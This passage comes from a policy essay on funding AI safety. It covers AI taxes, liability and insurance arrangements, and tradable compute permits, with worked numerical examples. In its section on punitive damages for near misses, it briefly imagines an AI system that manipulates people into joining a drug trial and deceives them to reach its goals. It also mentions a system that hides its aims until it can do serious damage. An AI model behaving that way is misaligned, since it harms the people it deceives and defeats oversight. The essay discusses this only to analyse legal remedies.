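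Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court on procedural grounds. Platforms count users in different ways, so the Commission had adopted a common method of counting them and set it out in the decisions that fixed each company's fee. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fee itself in place and kept the annulled decisions in force for up to a year after the judgment became final so that the Commission could correct the legal basis.

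The judgment doesn't bind New York, but DIGIT faces a similar choice. It could choose a base when it sends out the first bills, or adopt one by regulation beforehand, after companies have had a chance to comment. Adopting a regulation first is slower, but it leaves less to litigate, and DIGIT would choose the base before knowing exactly who will gain from it.

### What the proposed AI taxes would pay for

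American politicians have proposed much larger charges, mostly for purposes other than safety. Ramzanali lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation, and five general tax reforms. The purposes named in the paper's summary include raising public revenue, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, but not funding safety work.

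One argument for taxing the AI industry to raise revenue is that it pays little tax now. The three unprofitable developers owe no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Federal tax revenue could also fall if AI replaced many workers, because about three quarters of it comes from taxes on work.

| Base | Who pays first | Example | Proposed use of the money |
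|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre operators, chip importers and exporters | A tariff or export fee on AI chips | Safety research, an idea that Jones raised |
| Data centres | Operators and owners | Senator Ron Wyden's plan for an excise tax and changes to data centres' tax treatment | Partly help for displaced workers |
| Tokens or revenue | Large AI companies | A House bill with rates of 2 and 3 per cent | Creating jobs |
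| Training data | Whoever trains the model | A charge that rises with data and model size | Safety research or a basic income |
| Company shares | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time 50 per cent tax | Public ownership |

The House bill in the table is the most specific. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a company would owe either 2 per cent of the value of its tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes) or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is greater. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or lower and increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would create jobs in fields such as house building and child care.

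Charging developers the higher of a revenue tax and a token tax makes it harder for them to avoid paying by giving the product away. A developer with $40 billion in AI revenue would owe $1.2 billion under the revenue rule. If free users brought the value of its tokens above $60 billion, it would owe more under the token rule. But somebody has to decide what a free token is worth, and the developer will argue for a low figure. A tax on tokens sold also misses a dangerous model that its developer is still training.

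Data centres are easier to tax because utilities already meter their electricity and water. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Faivre and Cen show that the choice of what to tax affects what companies do. A tax on electricity rewards efficient training, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. Both taxes could also push computing abroad.

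Deciding what counts as AI is harder. For example, officials would have to decide whether to tax any of the electricity a search engine uses to produce results, since people's use of those results may indirectly produce data for training a model. A tax on advanced chips avoids some of this work because so few companies sell them, but a hospital would pay the same rate for its research cluster as a frontier developer.

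The tax on training data targets capability more closely than the others in the table. Sammet and Wale designed it to slow progress towards AI that matches people across most tasks. In its simplest version, the tax is proportional to the amount of new data multiplied by the model's number of parameters, or adjustable values. They set the rate so that the tax on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, would have been $1 billion, about 200 times what the model cost to train. The tax on a small model that detects skin cancer in photographs would be very low.

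They prefer a proportional tax to one that rises sharply above a certain size, because a sudden advance may make smaller models dangerous. If developers learned to build the same system with half the parameters, a proportional tax would fall by half, while a steep one might almost disappear. Adding up the tax at each stage of training also prevents developers from lowering it by splitting the data into batches.

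A reader of the proposal objected that carbon taxes suit a different problem, since 1,000 motorists do about 1,000 times as much harm as one. Much of the danger from AI may come from the first model to acquire a new ability, and no tax rate per byte of data matches that kind of harm. A tax as high as Sammet and Wale's would work more like a ban on large models than a charge for the harm they do.

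### When dearer compute makes AI less safe

Developers use chips both for safety research and for making models stronger, so a tax on compute raises the price of both. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) work out when such a tax helps. In their model, developers race for a prize and divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. A disaster harms all of them.

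For each developer, the model uses two equations:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if:

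θ > α / β

(A sentence in the paper's introduction states the condition the wrong way round, but the derivation supports this version.)

Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so α and β are both 0.5 and the threshold for θ is 1. A developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 against causing a disaster, which is a 90 per cent chance of safety. A tax then leads it to halve its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the weaker system is so much easier to control that the chance of safety rises to about 93 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the lost safety research matters more than the easier control, and the chance falls to about 88 per cent.

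Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments on how performance grows with compute but far fewer on safety. The model also leaves out companies entering or leaving the race, so it cannot show what happens if a tax drives out small developers.

A tax that exempted safety compute would probably avoid the problem, because only stronger models would become more expensive. But it would reward developers for calling ordinary work safety research. A small fee to fund an oversight office is much less concerning, since it would barely change how much compute anyone buys.

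Returning the tax money to one favoured developer as subsidised compute is also risky. In the model, a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader has resources to spare for safety. A smaller subsidy can make things worse by intensifying the race. Even favouring a developer that is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often lowers safety overall. These risks are a reason to spend the proceeds on research that everyone can use.

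### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A Pigouvian tax depends on the company expecting to pay for the harm it does. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) examine what happens when a developer is more optimistic than everyone else.

Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from releasing a model. It expects the model to do $20 million of harm to others, while the regulator expects $150 million. If the government taxes harm after it happens, the developer expects to keep $80 million and releases the model. The tax is correct on average by the regulator's estimate, but it doesn't stop a release that the regulator considers harmful. A developer that expects no harm would ignore even a very high tax on harm.

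Charging the regulator's $150 million in advance would stop the release. Advance charges work less well for trials, in which a developer gives the model to a limited number of people to learn about the risks. At any tax rate, an optimistic developer runs a larger trial than a pessimistic one, because it expects the trial to do less harm and to end in a profitable release. The regulator would need a different rate for each developer, but it cannot observe what developers believe. Asking them doesn't help, because optimistic developers could lower their tax by claiming to be pessimistic.

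Guerreiro and colleagues show that two direct rules produce the best result in their model. The regulator first caps the number of people in the trial, then uses the results to approve or forbid full release. A cap works for every developer because none would choose a smaller trial than the regulator wants. They concede that a tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the best plan, but such a tax would in effect be a prohibition.

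The result depends on being able to withdraw an AI system after a bad trial without lasting damage. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that misleads voters but not for a system that can copy itself or help someone make a weapon. The theoretical model also evaluates every decision using society's beliefs, so if the regulator relies on those beliefs and they are wrong, its approvals will be wrong too. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a tax alone. A cost-recovery fee can pay for the expert office that trials and approvals require, even if it changes no one's behaviour.

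### Voluntary funds

Administrative fees do not fund most open safety research. Some of its funding comes from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2023, the four companies and several philanthropic donors, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, announced more than $10 million for the fund. An outside institute ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over in 2025 after the institute closed.

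In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project with £15 million to fund research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026, the total had reached £27 million (roughly $36 million), and the project had selected about 60 research projects for its first grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian government and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Because a government institute runs the project, companies have less influence over which research it funds than they would in a fund run by their own association.

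Both funds are small compared with what developers spend on their own work. If Anthropic uses $700 million of compute a year for safety, as roughly estimated earlier, it spends the equivalent of the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million about every five days. A compulsory levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue on a single developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year, more than the two funds' combined announced totals.

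Voluntary funds can start without a new law and support work in several countries. But a donor can stop giving when money is short or when it dislikes the results, and other developers can benefit without contributing. A levy would solve both problems if the law reserved the money for research and let people who do not work for the paying companies choose the projects.

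## Using liability and insurance pools

Taxes and fees collect money before any harm occurs, whereas liability makes someone compensate the victims afterwards. Because companies know the liability rules in advance, those rules also determine who has a reason to pay for prevention.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and a $40 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard lowers the expected harm by $50 million, so a developer that has to compensate the victims saves money by installing it, but one that doesn't saves $40 million by doing nothing. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to pay for safeguards without anyone first agreeing on how to divide the cost. It does little for shared work, however. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers would still do too little safety research that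 benefits everyone.

### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability requires a developer to pay for harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas negligence requires it to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way.

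The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for precautions that are not yet customary. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone with a large car, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask an AI developer about its tests and safeguards, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. Suppose a developer has taken every customary precaution, and a new one would cost $20 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm. The developer has little reason to buy it under negligence, because the victims bear the remaining harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm, so it would save money by buying the precaution.

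US courts are more likely to apply negligence than strict liability to AI. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Courts also usually refuse to impose it for dangerous objects that have left the maker's control (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Negligence liability can still raise standards, because courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. The promises in the White House Accord could therefore matter in court even though the accord sets no penalties.

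### Splitting one loss

An AI agent that damages a hospital's computers may run on one company's model and another company's servers. A third company, the deployer, may have offered the agent to the user who gave the instructions. Suppose the hospital loses $100 million, and a court holds the model maker 50 per cent responsible, the cloud provider 10 per cent, the deployer 30 per cent and the user 10 per cent. The deployer has only $5 million and the user has nothing.

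If each party owes only its own share, the hospital receives $65 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can demand the full amount from any one of them. It would probably choose the model maker, which could then recover $10 million from the cloud provider and $5 million from the deployer. The model maker would bear $85 million, although it was only half responsible.

American lawmakers have proposed several ways of splitting such losses:

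- The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defects, and deployers liable for unauthorised modifications or deliberate misuse. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes that a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would impose joint and several liability if both the developer and the deployer contributed, as Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*.
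- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly causes damage.

Most of the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That will often be the model maker, but a deployer that gives an agent access to bank accounts without any checks should bear much of the loss too. Companies can also shift losses by contract. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the filing disclosed indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

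Liability is harder to apply to open-weight models because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, local law may apply to the company that offers it, but the original developer's liability is unsettled. The AI LEAD Act would make whoever modified the model without permission liable for some losses. That may not help a developer whose licence permits any modification, and people who remove safeguards often can't pay.

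Some effects of an open release are too indirect for courts to assign liability. The release might help other companies catch up and prompt a worried market leader to rush out a dangerous product. Weil doubts that the product's victims could sue the company that released the open model.

### When the harm is larger than the company

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $3 trillion of harm this year, the expected harm is $3 billion. But a firm worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected cost is $1 billion. It would refuse to pay $2 billion for a safeguard that removed the whole danger, even under strict liability and perfect courts. A firm worth $100 billion would face an expected cost of only $100 million for an equally dangerous model.

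Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, and it also distorts the choice of safeguards. Halving the chance of the disaster is worth $1.5 billion to society and $500 million to the trillion-dollar firm. Halving the harm to $1.5 trillion is worth the same to society but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way. Developers therefore have especially little reason to pay for measures that contain a disaster after it starts.

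Four remedies would make developers pay for more of this risk.

| Remedy | Who pays | Formula | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Each developer | Expected claims up to the policy limit, plus the insurer's costs and profit | Every year, before any harm |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | Unpaid damages × each developer's share of their combined riskiness | After the responsible developer runs out of money |
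| AI superfund | Large developers, and perhaps companies that adopt AI | Public recovery costs × each company's share of the cause | After the public has borne the costs |
| Punitive damages | The developer responsible for a near miss | Expected harm it could never pay for ÷ expected number of near misses | After a small accident that could have been far worse |

### Compulsory insurance

If the trillion-dollar firm had to insure the full $3 trillion, its premium would be at least $3 billion a year. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would then save the firm money.

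But no insurer sells that much cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That is one sixty-thousandth of $3 trillion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Many insurers are trying to reduce their exposure, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

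*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory cover only for frontier developers and a few named kinds of catastrophe. It warns against letting a developer buy the cover from an insurer it owns, since claims would still be paid only from the developer's own money. It also warns against requiring cover that nobody sells, which would in effect ban frontier development. It therefore favours a mutual insurer, which the developers would own together.

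*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that a mutual also enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund research. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes adding catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but take their money if a disaster happens. These bonds could raise more than insurers can, though probably not $3 trillion.

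### How the nuclear industry shares the bill

The closest working model of joint payment is the system covering American nuclear reactors under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended several times. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

Each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Including the insurance and a possible 5 per cent surcharge, about $16.3 billion is available, according to the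 Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

Suppose a reactor accident causes $10 billion of harm. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and the pool splits the other $9.5 billion equally among 95 reactors, at $100 million each. The owner of the reactor that had the accident owes no more per reactor than the other owners. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait more than four years for full payment.

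No accident has ever required these joint payments. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost about $71 million in claims and legal fees, which ordinary insurance covered. The pool therefore shows that an industry can accept joint liability, but whether the payments would arrive smoothly is untested.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage. If one reactor in the United States had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing that much damage (an invented figure), the uncovered $73.7 billion would amount to about $740,000 a year in expected damage, or about two thirds of the average premium. Supporters reply that victims get a more certain source of money than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Reactor owners also have to give up most of their legal defences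 after a severe release.

Copying the cap would make the insolvency problem worse for AI. If liability were limited to $16.3 billion, the trillion-dollar firm's expected cost from the $3 trillion disaster would fall from $1 billion to $16.3 million. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent the disaster. AI regulators could copy the joint payments without limiting what the responsible developer owes.

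### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness, estimated from factors such as compute, parameter counts and AI revenue. The proposal borrows from American deposit insurance, which charges banks partly according to risk, and from state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

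After the $3 trillion disaster, the responsible firm would pay $1 trillion and leave $2 trillion unpaid. Suppose four other developers, each worth $500 billion, have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10. Their shares of the unpaid amount would be $800 billion, $600 billion, $400 billion and $200 billion. The first two could pay only $500 billion each, so both would go bankrupt and the victims would still be $400 billion short.

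Under this arrangement, the responsible firm still expects to lose $1 billion. The arrangement gives the extra incentive to its rivals, so the effect on prevention depends on whether they can make the firm behave more safely. Friedman expects the firms to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share techniques, since each would have money at stake in the others' accidents.

In the example, the four rivals together face an expected cost of $1.6 billion, but none faces more than $500 million. If inspecting the risky firm and fixing the problem cost $1 billion, no rival would pay for it alone. They would need a mutual or a similar body to divide the bill, and a right to inspect the firm, which would be reluctant to show competitors its research.

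*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for nuclear operators, as critical to that industry's self-regulation. This precedent is encouraging, but nuclear operators are not racing to be first with a new technology, and a government regulator inspects all their plants. AI companies would therefore probably be less willing to monitor one another.

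The joint body could also become a cartel. Companies that meet to agree on safe release dates could use the same meetings to delay a cheaper competitor. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive competition law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Hawley has rejected such exemptions for AI companies and objects to "them colluding any further". A narrower exemption could cover tests and incident reports, exclude prices and release dates, and require a public official to attend the meetings.

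Shared liability can also punish careful firms. In the earlier three-company example, A had the most compute and strong safeguards, while C was small and careless. If B caused a disaster and couldn't cover the damages, A would owe 71 per cent of the unpaid amount if shares were based on compute, but 38 per cent if they were based on risk-weighted compute. Friedman's suggested measures mostly capture size, so A would need a separate reduction for its safeguards. Even then, it would pay for an accident it did not cause. Friedman's best reply is that someone has to bear the loss, and at present the victims do, though they can do even less to prevent it.

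Developers may also take more risks if others share their losses. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own money before anyone else pays. But the firm's collapse could interrupt valuable safety work or put its models in worse hands, so he also considers starting the joint payments earlier and making the firm repay them as a loan.

### An AI superfund

Shared residual liability requires a court to find one developer responsible, whereas a superfund could collect from several companies when nobody can trace the harm to one model. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) takes the idea from Vermont's climate superfund law, under which companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases must pay a proportional share of the state's costs.

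Suppose a state spends $1 billion recovering from cyberattacks, and investigators attribute a fifth of the damage to AI. Developers would together owe $200 million, and a developer that accounted for half of AI's contribution would owe $100 million. Frazier also suggests making companies that adopt AI pay the public cost of the unemployment they cause.

The superfund's weak point is attribution. Frazier concedes that tracing a meaningful fraction of attacks to AI is a big assumption, and he gives no formula for dividing that fraction among developers. Companies would also challenge a law that charged them for conduct that was legal at the time. A superfund could spend some of its money preparing for future attacks, but it would still depend on companies staying in business long enough to pay.

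### Charging for near misses

Weil's punitive damages would apply before the catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals, which could do far more harm in another setting. Weil would also make those responsible pay for that larger risk.

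In the $3 trillion example, the firm cannot pay for $2 trillion of the harm, which leaves an expected cost of $2 billion. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, the firm can expect one this year, and punitive damages of $2 billion would make up for that cost. If they are only 10 times as common, the damages for each would have to be $200 billion, which would bankrupt a developer worth $100 billion, so the deterrent would fail again. Weil acknowledges that his remedy depends on frequent warnings. A system that hid its aims until it could do serious damage might not give any warning.

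Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the trial participants received $10 million in compensation, punitive damages would normally stay below $100 million. The Court has also compared punitive damages with the harm that might have occurred, so the limit could be looser for a near miss.

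### Why nobody can pay for extinction

Compensation moves money from people who escaped a disaster to people who suffered it. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, pay or receive it. Shared liability would not help, because the other developers would be dead too. The threat of damages would not make a developer more cautious either, since its owners would already stand to lose their company and their lives.

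Compulsory insurance has the same gap, even though developers pay for it in advance. An insurer that will never have to pay a claim for extinction has no reason to include that risk in its premium. A government that wants developers to pay for the risk has to charge them before an extinction, through fees on dangerous development or punitive damages after near misses. It can also restrict dangerous development directly.

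## Using tradable compute permits

A government that restricts dangerous development directly has to decide how much each company gives up. It could order every developer to cut its training by a quarter, but that might take only spare capacity at one company and cut into the main project at another. Under cap-and-trade, the government instead limits total compute, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets holders sell them. Companies that can easily do without some compute can then sell permits to companies that can't.

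With a tax on compute, the government sets the price and has to guess how much companies will use. If it issues tradable permits instead, it can limit the total amount used, but companies can't be sure what the permits will cost. Permits are therefore better suited to a government that wants a firm limit on training than to one that wants a steady income.

Most experience with tradable permits comes from pollution control. When American regulators phased lead out of petrol, trading between refineries saved about $250 million a year, a fifth of the total cost, according to Schwartz's *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report*. Estimates of the savings from trading acid-rain permits range from 15 to 90 per cent. Weisbach (2023) points out in *Regulatory Trading* that regulators rarely use trading outside environmental and natural-resources law. Exceptions include taxi licences and airport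 landing slots.

### From the threshold to the fine

A permit scheme for compute would have seven steps:

1. Define the compute that needs a permit.
2. Set a cap for each period, such as a year.
3. Issue permits up to the cap, by auction, by lottery or in proportion to past use.
4. Let holders trade, and keep a register of who owns what.
5. Measure how much each company uses.
6. Penalise any company that uses more than its permits cover.
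7. Revise the cap for the next period.

The definition could start from existing rules. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and an American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the higher threshold will rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. Only a few companies can train at that scale, and only once or twice a year. That makes reporting easy, but a market with so few buyers would not produce a reliable price.

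The regulator also has to decide which stages of development count toward the cap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because measuring again after every later adjustment would be impractical. But developers could then avoid the cap by moving compute to other stages, the same loophole that a charge on training alone would leave.

The right penalty depends on how often the regulator catches developers who are short of permits. If a permit costs $2 million and random audits find one missing permit in ten, cheating pays unless the fine exceeds $20 million for each missing permit. Christoph proposes random audits with escalating penalties, which are cheaper than monitoring every training run. But a developer that beats its competitors with an illegally trained model might gladly pay the fine and keep the model, so the regulator should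 also be able to forbid its use.

### Two firms and 150 permits

In an invented example, firms A and B each use 100 units of compute a year, and the government caps their combined use at 150. Giving up a unit costs A $2 million in lost business and B $6 million.

If each firm has to cut 25 units, A loses $50 million and B loses $150 million, for a total of $200 million. If they can trade permits, A makes the whole 50-unit cut at a cost of $100 million and B cuts nothing. Permits sell for $2 million because A still uses 50 units and would give up another for anything above that price.

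Who bears the $100 million cost of the cuts depends on how the government issues the permits. If each firm gets 75 free permits, A spends $100 million on its cuts but sells 25 permits to B for $50 million, so each firm loses $50 million. If the government auctions all 150 permits, A pays $100 million for 50 of them in addition to the $100 million it spends on cuts, and B pays $200 million for the other 100.

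| | A's loss, $ million | B's loss, $ million | State's income, $ million | Net cost to all three, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts, no trade | 50 | 150 | 0 | 200 |
| Free permits, with trade | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Auctioned permits | 200 | 200 | 300 | 100 |

Trading saves $100 million whether or not the permits are free. The government can achieve this without knowing either firm's costs, which is a large advantage because both firms would exaggerate them if asked.

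The permit price is less certain than the saving from trade. With free permits and only two traders, A could hold out for anything up to $6 million. At $4 million, A would break even and B would lose $100 million. A market of five or six frontier developers would have some of the same problem, so the government should not assume that the benefits of trade will go to the companies that need them most.

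### Free permits or an auction

Companies wouldn't use more compute if they got their permits for free instead of buying them. Schwartz compares a free permit to a ticket that a tout finds on the ground. The tout still charges the going price and just makes more profit. Similarly, company A gives up $2 million whenever it uses a free permit that it could have sold, so it makes the same cuts and has the same reason to raise its prices as it would if it had bought the permit.

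Giving permits away has the same financial effect as auctioning them and refunding the revenue to the firms. If the state split its $300 million in auction revenue equally between the two firms, each would get $150 million back and end up $50 million worse off, as it would with free permits. Giving permits away therefore means spending $300 million on the existing companies, and the government ought to defend that decision as it would any other grant of that size.

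Newcomers get no free permits, and established companies may also refuse to sell them any. At American airports, new airlines have accused large ones of colluding to hoard landing slots. In 2011, the aviation regulator approved a slot swap between Delta and US Airways on condition that small and new carriers could bid for some of the slots. A compute regulator could reserve a share of permits for new developers from the start.

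The main economic argument for free permits is that companies may otherwise move abroad. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, call this AI leakage, after the carbon leakage that free permits are meant to limit in climate policy. The political argument is that the auction in the example costs each firm four times as much as free permits do. Phasing out free permits gradually would partly address both arguments. Schwartz prefers auctions, but suggests that American regulators justify them by their effect on competition, because a court might treat a charge meant to raise money as a tax, which only Congress can impose.

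### Three proposals with different aims

Three proposals from 2026 use permits for different purposes. Bornstein and Bedi published theirs in January, and Christoph's proposal for risk-weighted permits followed in February. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its preferred course, Plan A, includes permits to build computing hardware and robots.

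| | Risk-weighted permits | AI allowances | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reward safeguards in high-stakes training | Save energy and help smaller companies | Buy time for safety research and share the gains |
| What a permit covers | Training compute multiplied by a risk weight | Power for running models | New computing hardware or robots |
| Cap | A total for each period, with no figure given | Depends on how much companies compute | Low enough to hold economic growth to one doubling a year |
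| Who receives permits | Developers, with auctions | Large users, free | The highest bidders |
| Use of the revenue | Audits and safety work, mainly in countries that lack them | None to spend | Mostly a dividend for citizens |

### How risk weights can raise the total

In Christoph's scheme, a developer's risk weight would depend on independent evaluations, and the number of permits it needs would follow from the weight:

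permits needed = compute × risk weight

A developer too small to move the market price saves 50 permits by halving the weight on 100 units of compute. At $2 million each, those permits are worth $100 million, so any safeguard that halves the weight for less than that pays for itself.

However, the cap now limits weighted compute, so the physical amount can rise. Suppose A improves its safeguards until its weight falls from 1 to 0.5, while B stays at 1. A can use 100 units with 50 permits, and B can use 100 units with the other 100. Together they use 200 units again, as much as they would without a cap. If A's weight fell any further, the market would have spare permits, the price would drop to zero, and B would lose its financial reason to improve.

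That may be a good outcome if A's training really has become half as dangerous. But if the evaluators were too generous and the correct weight was 0.75, the two firms together would need 175 permits, not 150. The regulator could lower the cap as weights fall, or set a second limit on unweighted compute. Banking regulators similarly require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital against all their assets, whatever the risk weights.

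### Allowances for efficient companies

Bornstein and Bedi want companies to do more with less computing power. Their cap would cover only running models for consumers, because they think capping training would be unrealistic and would harm research. They estimate that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts alone takes about 10²⁷ calculations a year, roughly as many as training one of the most advanced models.

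Each large company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

allowances = calculations × benchmark power per calculation × assistance factor

The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish violations. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of calculation, and the benchmark is 0.9 allowances per unit. With a factor of 1, each receives 90 allowances. The less efficient company uses 1 allowance per unit and has to buy 10 more, while the other uses 0.6 per unit and can sell 30.

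The proposal includes a proof that companies would compute less. It assumes that a company weighs better performance against the cost of each calculation, and gives the best amount of computing as:

calculations = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

Here *a* is the running cost of a calculation, *b* is the price of permission to perform it, and *k* measures how fast errors fall as computing increases. If *k* is 1 and permission costs as much as running the calculation, the company computes 29 per cent less than it would if permission were free. The number of free allowances does not appear in the formula because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the price it could have sold it for.

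The proof is weaker than it looks because it assumes a permit price instead of deriving one from supply and demand. If every company had allowances to spare, nobody would buy them, and computing would return to its old level. The proof also treats each company's allocation as fixed, although the formula gives more allowances to companies that compute more. If calculations doubled in a year and the benchmark fell by 10 per cent, the number of allowances would still rise by 80 per cent. The scheme is therefore closer to an efficiency standard than a cap. It might reduce waste and give efficient start-ups something to sell, but it would do little about catastrophic risk. A company with a dangerous but efficient model could run more copies of it and still profit from selling its spare allowances.

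### Plan A's auctions and dividend

Plan A limits the production of computing hardware and robots. Companies bid for permits to build either, and can resell the permits. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes countries using this system to keep growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers", and this limit is very loose by ordinary standards.

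Most of the permit fees would go to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives the scenario's amounts as $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Paying the 2032 amount to about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion a year, or around 40 per cent of current US GDP. These sums are possible only if the economy grows as explosively as the scenario assumes. Adults outside the United States and China would get much less, an average of $1,200 a year at first.

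The dividend is meant to support people who have lost their jobs to AI. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have a job by 2036–37. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat the combination as a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They expect it to be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because companies pay before they build. The combination would spread the income from the machines, but a small group would still own them.

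A dividend might make the cap popular, though it also gives voters a stake in selling more permits. In the two-firm example, raising the cap from 150 to 190 units would leave the price at $2 million and lift revenue from $300 million to $380 million. A regulator who wanted to slow development for safety's sake could find that every household had a reason to object. (A tighter cap could also raise revenue if it pushed the price up far enough, but voters may not want to gamble their income on it.)

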